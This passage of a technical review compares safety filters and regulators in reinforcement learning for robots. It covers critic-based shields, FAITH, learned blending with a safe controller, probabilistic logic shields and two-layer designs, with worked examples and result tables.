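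Three or five seeds will not be enough to compare methods if violation counts vary as much as they do in the existing studies. Cao and colleagues' hard switch averaged 50.0 violations on the quadrotor, with a standard deviation of 53.7. If another method halved both the average and the standard deviation, each method would need about 45 runs, by the usual approximation, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That many runs is practical in a simulator but not on most physical robots.

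The most useful experiment would gradually make the predictive filter's model worse. With an accurate model, the filter should have almost no violations, which a regulator that learns from violations cannot match. As the model's error grows beyond its bound, the filter's violations should increase, while the regulator's stay the same because it uses no model. The two counts may cross at some level of error. An engineer who knew that level could compare it with their own model's error to choose between the filter and the regulator.

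## Can hard and soft correction be combined?

A filter's guarantee fails when its model is wrong, and a regulator offers no guarantee. Engineers have tried several designs between the two. Some let a filter violate its constraint but apply a penalty when it does, and others train a soft correction until it behaves almost like a hard one. Engineers can also run a regulator and a filter in sequence.

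### A filter that yields when its critics disagree

The barrier-function filters described earlier execute the nearest action that meets a safety condition. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz replace the engineer's barrier function with five learned critics. Each predicts whether a walking robot will avoid failure for the next H time steps. The critics learn from simulated falls, which become rare as the robot improves, so the training method keeps unsafe examples in a separate buffer and draws 80% of each batch from it.

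The filter approximates the predicted safety as a linear function of the action. Let u₀ be the proposed action, a the gradient of predicted safety with respect to the action, and c the level that aᵀu has to reach. The filter then solves

minimise ‖u − u₀‖² + λξ², subject to aᵀu + σξ ≥ c and ξ ≥ 0.

The slack ξ lets the action fall short of the constraint, and λ sets its price. The slack counts in proportion to σ, the standard deviation of the five predictions. If the critics agree exactly, σ is 0 and the constraint is strict. With only one constraint, the solution has a simple formula. Whenever u₀ falls short, the filter executes

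u = u₀ + a(c − aᵀu₀) / (‖a‖² + σ²/λ).

This is the formula of Dalal and colleagues' safety layer, except for the term σ²/λ in the denominator. A larger σ increases the denominator and shrinks the correction.

Take the cart at 0.8 m/s with a proposed acceleration of 3, and let predicted safety be the margin below the speed limit after the next step. Then a is −0.1, c is −0.2 and the proposal falls short by 0.1. With λ = 1, the result depends on σ as follows:

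| Disagreement σ | Executed acceleration (m/s²) | Speed after 0.1 s (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 1.05 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 1.08 |

The predicted danger is the same in every row. Only the disagreement between the critics differs, and the cart goes faster as it grows.

Ju and colleagues set λ to 1,000, which makes the effect much weaker. At σ = 0.2 the cart would accelerate at 2.004 m/s². The slack then matters mainly where changing the action hardly changes the predicted safety. If a were −0.001, a strict filter would have to change the acceleration by 100 m/s² to make up the shortfall, and the slack would reduce that change to about 2.4 m/s².

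Ju and colleagues argue that a safety filter should intervene less when its predictions are noisy, because a given shortfall should then count for less. They also argue that the filter needs a way to respond when it cannot meet the constraint at all. Another reason to intervene less is that when the critics' estimates of an action's safety are unreliable, their estimates of how to correct it probably are too. In one test on uneven ground, a version of the critic predicted a sharp drop in safety that did not happen. The critics' disagreement peaked at about the same moment, and the filter made corrections the robot didn't need.

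But robots also tend to fall in unfamiliar states, and a weaker correction relies more on a policy that may have been trained on no more data from those states than the critics. The Gaussian-process filter described earlier, by contrast, becomes more conservative where it has little data. Weakening the correction is reasonable if the only alternative is a guess. If a known safe action is available, such as braking in the cart example, uncertainty is a reason to use it.

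The design partly compensates for the slack by averaging only the most pessimistic predictions before applying the constraint. With five critics and the paper's setting, these are the lowest two. If the critics predict 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3, the ordinary average is 0.7, but the filter uses 0.4, which is below its safety margin of 0.5. Disagreement among the critics therefore makes the filter intervene sooner, though less forcefully.

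In simulation, a four-legged robot with this filter completed more episodes under random pushes than one trained with PPO alone or with a learned barrier function. The experiments do not isolate the slack, so they can't settle whether yielding helped. They do show a limit to looking ahead. A horizon of 25 steps, or half a second, worked better than 50 steps, which made the filter too cautious. (The appendix lists a horizon of 5, so it is unclear which one the main results used.)

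The two versions require different prior knowledge. One uses a differentiable simulator to predict the next state. The other gives the action to the critics as an input and needs no model after training. The second version performed better under pushes and on uneven ground, where the simulator's model no longer matched the robot's motion.

### A soft loss that produces a hard filter

FAITH, the learned filter that kept a humanoid robot out of a protected area, also adds a correction to the proposed action, as the safety editor does. Zhang and colleagues start the correction network close to the identity, so that at first it changes almost nothing. The network then learns to minimise

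‖ã − a‖² + λ·max(0, Q(s, ã) + δ),

where a is the proposal, ã the executed action and δ a safety margin. The critic Q predicts the worst harm that will occur at any future moment if the robot acts as safely as possible after ã. A positive value means a violation. The weight λ grows during training.

With a large enough λ, the result is a hard projection, even though both terms look like soft penalties. Suppose the cart's predicted harm is its excess speed after the next step, 0.1ã − 0.2, and δ is 0. For a proposal of 3, the best executed acceleration is 3 − 0.05λ until that reaches 2. At λ = 10, the cart accelerates at 2.5 and exceeds its speed limit. At λ = 20, it accelerates at exactly 2, and raising λ further changes nothing because the second term is already zero. The regulator's loss has no such threshold when the cost rises smoothly, so its weights always affect how far it shrinks an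 action.

An experiment with a simulated point mass shows a similar threshold. The mass had to stay between two walls but earned more reward nearer to them. With a quarter of the chosen final weight, almost every test episode ended in a violation. With half the weight, 99.99% of episodes were safe, and with the full weight or double, all of them were. The return at full weight was −220.6, close to the −219.4 of a policy trained under an exact filter.

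When the critic predicts that every action is unsafe, the second term is positive for every action, and minimising it leads the filter towards the action with the least predicted harm. Zhang and colleagues prove that the predicted harm of the filter's chosen action exceeds the lowest possible value by at most D²/λ, where D is the largest distance between two actions. They assume that training minimises the loss exactly.

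They tested this by pushing the humanoid near a protected area. The robot learned to fall away from the area when it could not keep its balance. With FAITH, it stayed out in 85.5% of episodes, compared with 21.5% without a filter and 84.5% with the best of several barrier-function filters. The one-point lead over the barrier function could easily be chance in 4,096 episodes, and FAITH's return was about 30% lower. When all methods failed, FAITH's robot went slightly less far into the area on average, but the depth varied far more between episodes than between methods.

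Least harm here means the lowest peak violation, regardless of how long the violation lasts. If a gust has pushed the cart to 1.05 m/s, the peak is already at least 0.05 m/s above the limit, so coasting and braking are equally good by this measure. An ideal FAITH filter would reduce a proposed acceleration of 1 to 0 and leave the cart above its limit, much as a regulator would. The measure works better for the humanoid, because the deepest intrusion usually comes after the push.

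FAITH doesn't need a dynamics model, but it needs a signed measure of harm, such as the distance to the protected area, and violations to learn from. Because it starts near the identity, it protects little at first, and the safety rates above come from tests after training. Zhang and colleagues state that the controller has no formal guarantee because of learning errors and the finite weight.

### Sharing control with a safe controller

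AutoSafe, described earlier, mixes the policy's action with that of a safe controller, using a weight that depends on the distance to the limit. An earlier method learns the weight instead. Tian, Hamedmoghadam and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems*, execute

ã = β(s)·a_safe + (1 − β(s))·a,

where a comes from a SAC policy and a_safe from a controller that plans several steps ahead with an estimated model. A small network outputs β(s). It starts close to 1 in every state, so the safe controller is in charge at first. Training then adjusts β(s) to maximise the predicted return of the mixed action.

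β should fall mostly in states where the agent has experience, because the training data come from states it has visited. In unfamiliar states, the safe controller keeps most of the control instead of yielding under uncertainty. This may not always hold, because one network computes β for all states, so lowering it in familiar states can also lower it in unfamiliar ones.

Tian and colleagues counted failures in the first 100 training episodes of four simulated tasks and averaged the counts over five seeds. An episode ended when the system crossed a safety limit.

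| Method | Blood glucose, insulin only | Blood glucose, two hormones | Chemical reactor | Cart-pole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned blending | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Safe controller alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Residual learning | 7.8 | 5.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Safety editor | 6.8 | 74.6 | 97.2 | 17.4 |
| Plain SAC | 19.0 | 59.4 | 99.2 | 93.6 |

The safe controller had no failures either, so the safety came mostly from its model. Blending increased return, which after training matched plain SAC's on the cart-pole and exceeded it in the other three tasks. The safety editor had no access to the model in this test. Pretraining it in a simulator built from the same model reduced its failures, but it still failed in three of the four tasks.

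The method worked even with a fairly inaccurate model. In the insulin task, failures occurred only when two of the simulated patient's parameters were at most three eighths of their estimated values. The safe controller caused all of these failures because it relied on the inaccurate estimates.

The safety of the trained system is harder to judge. Tian and colleagues prove that if the policy becomes optimal, β goes to 0 and the safe controller loses its influence. Safety then depends on whether the policy has learned from the reward to avoid failure. AdaLam, which also sets its weight by return alone, had far more violations than plain SAC on Cao and colleagues' quadrotor.

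Averaging can also create a danger that neither controller would cause alone. If the safe controller steers left around a pillar and the policy steers right, the average may steer straight into it.

### Making unsafe actions less likely

When an agent chooses from a finite menu, correction can change the probabilities instead of the action. Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, multiply the policy's probability for each action by the probability that the action is safe, then rescale:

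π⁺(a|s) = P(safe|s,a)·π(a|s) / P_π(safe|s).

The denominator is the probability that an action drawn from the original policy is safe. Actions whose probability of being safe is higher than the denominator become more likely, and the others less likely.

In the paper's driving example, the sensors give an 80% chance of an obstacle ahead, and accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash 90% of the time. Accelerating is therefore safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. Suppose the policy accelerates or brakes with probability 0.5 each, and braking is always safe. The probabilistic shield lowers the probability of accelerating to 0.14/0.64, or about 22%. An ordinary shield has to round the sensor reading to "obstacle" or "no obstacle", so it would forbid accelerating here. If the reading were 40%, the ordinary shield would not interfere, while the probabilistic shield would still lower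 the probability of accelerating from 50% to 39%.

If an action is certain to be unsafe, its probability becomes zero, so ordinary masking is a special case of this formula. At any other level of risk, a policy can largely override the shield by giving the action a high enough probability. If the policy accelerates with probability 0.99 in the first example, the shield lowers that only to about 0.97. Yang and colleagues therefore add a loss of −log P_π⁺(safe|s), which trains the policy itself towards safer actions. The calculation is differentiable, so the policy can learn from the estimated safety of actions it has not taken.

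Yang and colleagues' shield needs safety rules and sensors that output probabilities, but not a full model of the environment. They tested it in two grid games and a car-racing game, with five seeds per setting. With noisy sensors, it had 51% fewer violations than PPO and about 25% fewer than a shield that rejects actions, and its returns were similar or slightly higher.

In the racing game, the rejecting shield caused 18% more violations than PPO without a shield, even with perfect sensors, because it strictly enforced incomplete rules. The sensors detected grass next to the car, but the rules did not account for the car's momentum. The probabilistic shield halved PPO's violations in the same game, partly because its policy could still learn from what actually happened.

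Rules that cover more steps improve safety but quickly become slow to evaluate. In one of the grid games, looking three steps ahead instead of one reduced the normalised violation count from 0.82 to 0.57, but at four steps a single evaluation took 27 seconds. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026), which builds on this method, says that such rules may also be cumbersome to write exactly. The method handles only discrete actions, so it could not replace a regulator on a robot with continuous motor commands.

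### A regulator with a filter behind it

The two mechanisms could be kept separate and applied in sequence. The regulator would scale the policy's action, and a hard filter would then check the scaled action and override it only if it was unsafe. The filter has to come last because the regulator could otherwise weaken its corrections, for example by halving an emergency braking command.

The filter could reverse an action, which scaling cannot do. The regulator could keep the cart further from the limit, so the filter would intervene less often and the motion would be less jerky. Combining them would not necessarily save computing time, because a predictive filter has to search for a safe plan at every step, even if it leaves the action unchanged. Exploration might not improve much either, because a well-trained regulator clips actions itself, so some of the action aliasing would move from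 the filter to the regulator.

The two layers would also interfere during training. A good filter prevents the violations that a regulator needs to learn from, so the regulator would stop scaling actions. One remedy would be to record a cost whenever the filter intervenes, similar to the correction penalties used with projection filters. The regulator could then learn to keep the robot away from the limit without the robot ever crossing it, which a regulator without a filter cannot do.

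Combining the two still requires all the prior knowledge that the filter needs. The safety guarantee comes entirely from the filter in the last layer, and putting a regulator before it does not correct errors in the filter's model. Alshiekh and colleagues name the need for a model as the main downside of shielding. Using a learned filter as the last layer would remove that need but also give up the guarantee.

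The master's thesis *Closed-loop Real-time Safety Critic as Guardrail in Robotics* (Chen and Nan, 2026) tests an arrangement of this learned kind, adding two layers to a fixed policy. At moderate risk, a soft correction searches near the proposed action for one with a lower predicted collision risk. A learned recovery policy takes over if the robot is very close to an obstacle, is moving towards it and has a high predicted collision risk. Disagreement between two critics can also trigger the soft correction, so uncertainty leads to more intervention in this design.

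The table shows the share of episodes with at least one collision in two simulated mazes, averaged over three seeds.

| Correction | Medium maze | Large maze |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.3% | 63.3% |
| Soft correction only | 46.3% | 46.3% |
| Recovery only | 41.7% | 51.0% |
| Both | 30.7% | 40.3% |

Each layer reduced collisions, and using both reduced them most, with almost no change in how often the robot reached its goal. If each layer removed the same fraction of collisions with or without the other, using both would leave about 31% of collisions in the medium maze and 37% in the large one. The measured values are close to these, so the layers seem to prevent largely different collisions.

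In a simulated task where a robot arm had to lift an object over a wall, the arm touched the wall on 26.8% of steps without correction, 3.3% with recovery alone and 0.5% with recovery and the soft layer together. The soft layer also reduced takeovers from 12.6 to 10.8 per episode. These results come from a single training run per version, so part of the difference between 3.3% and 0.5% may be chance.

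The thesis supports using two layers, but its last layer is not a hard filter. Almost a third of episodes in the medium maze still included a collision. Because the policy was frozen, the experiments also provide no evidence about exploration.

AutoSafe comes closer to the arrangement with a guarantee because its safe controller eventually takes over completely, but its soft and hard layers use the same model. No published study appears to have placed a model-based filter behind a regulator that learns from cost.
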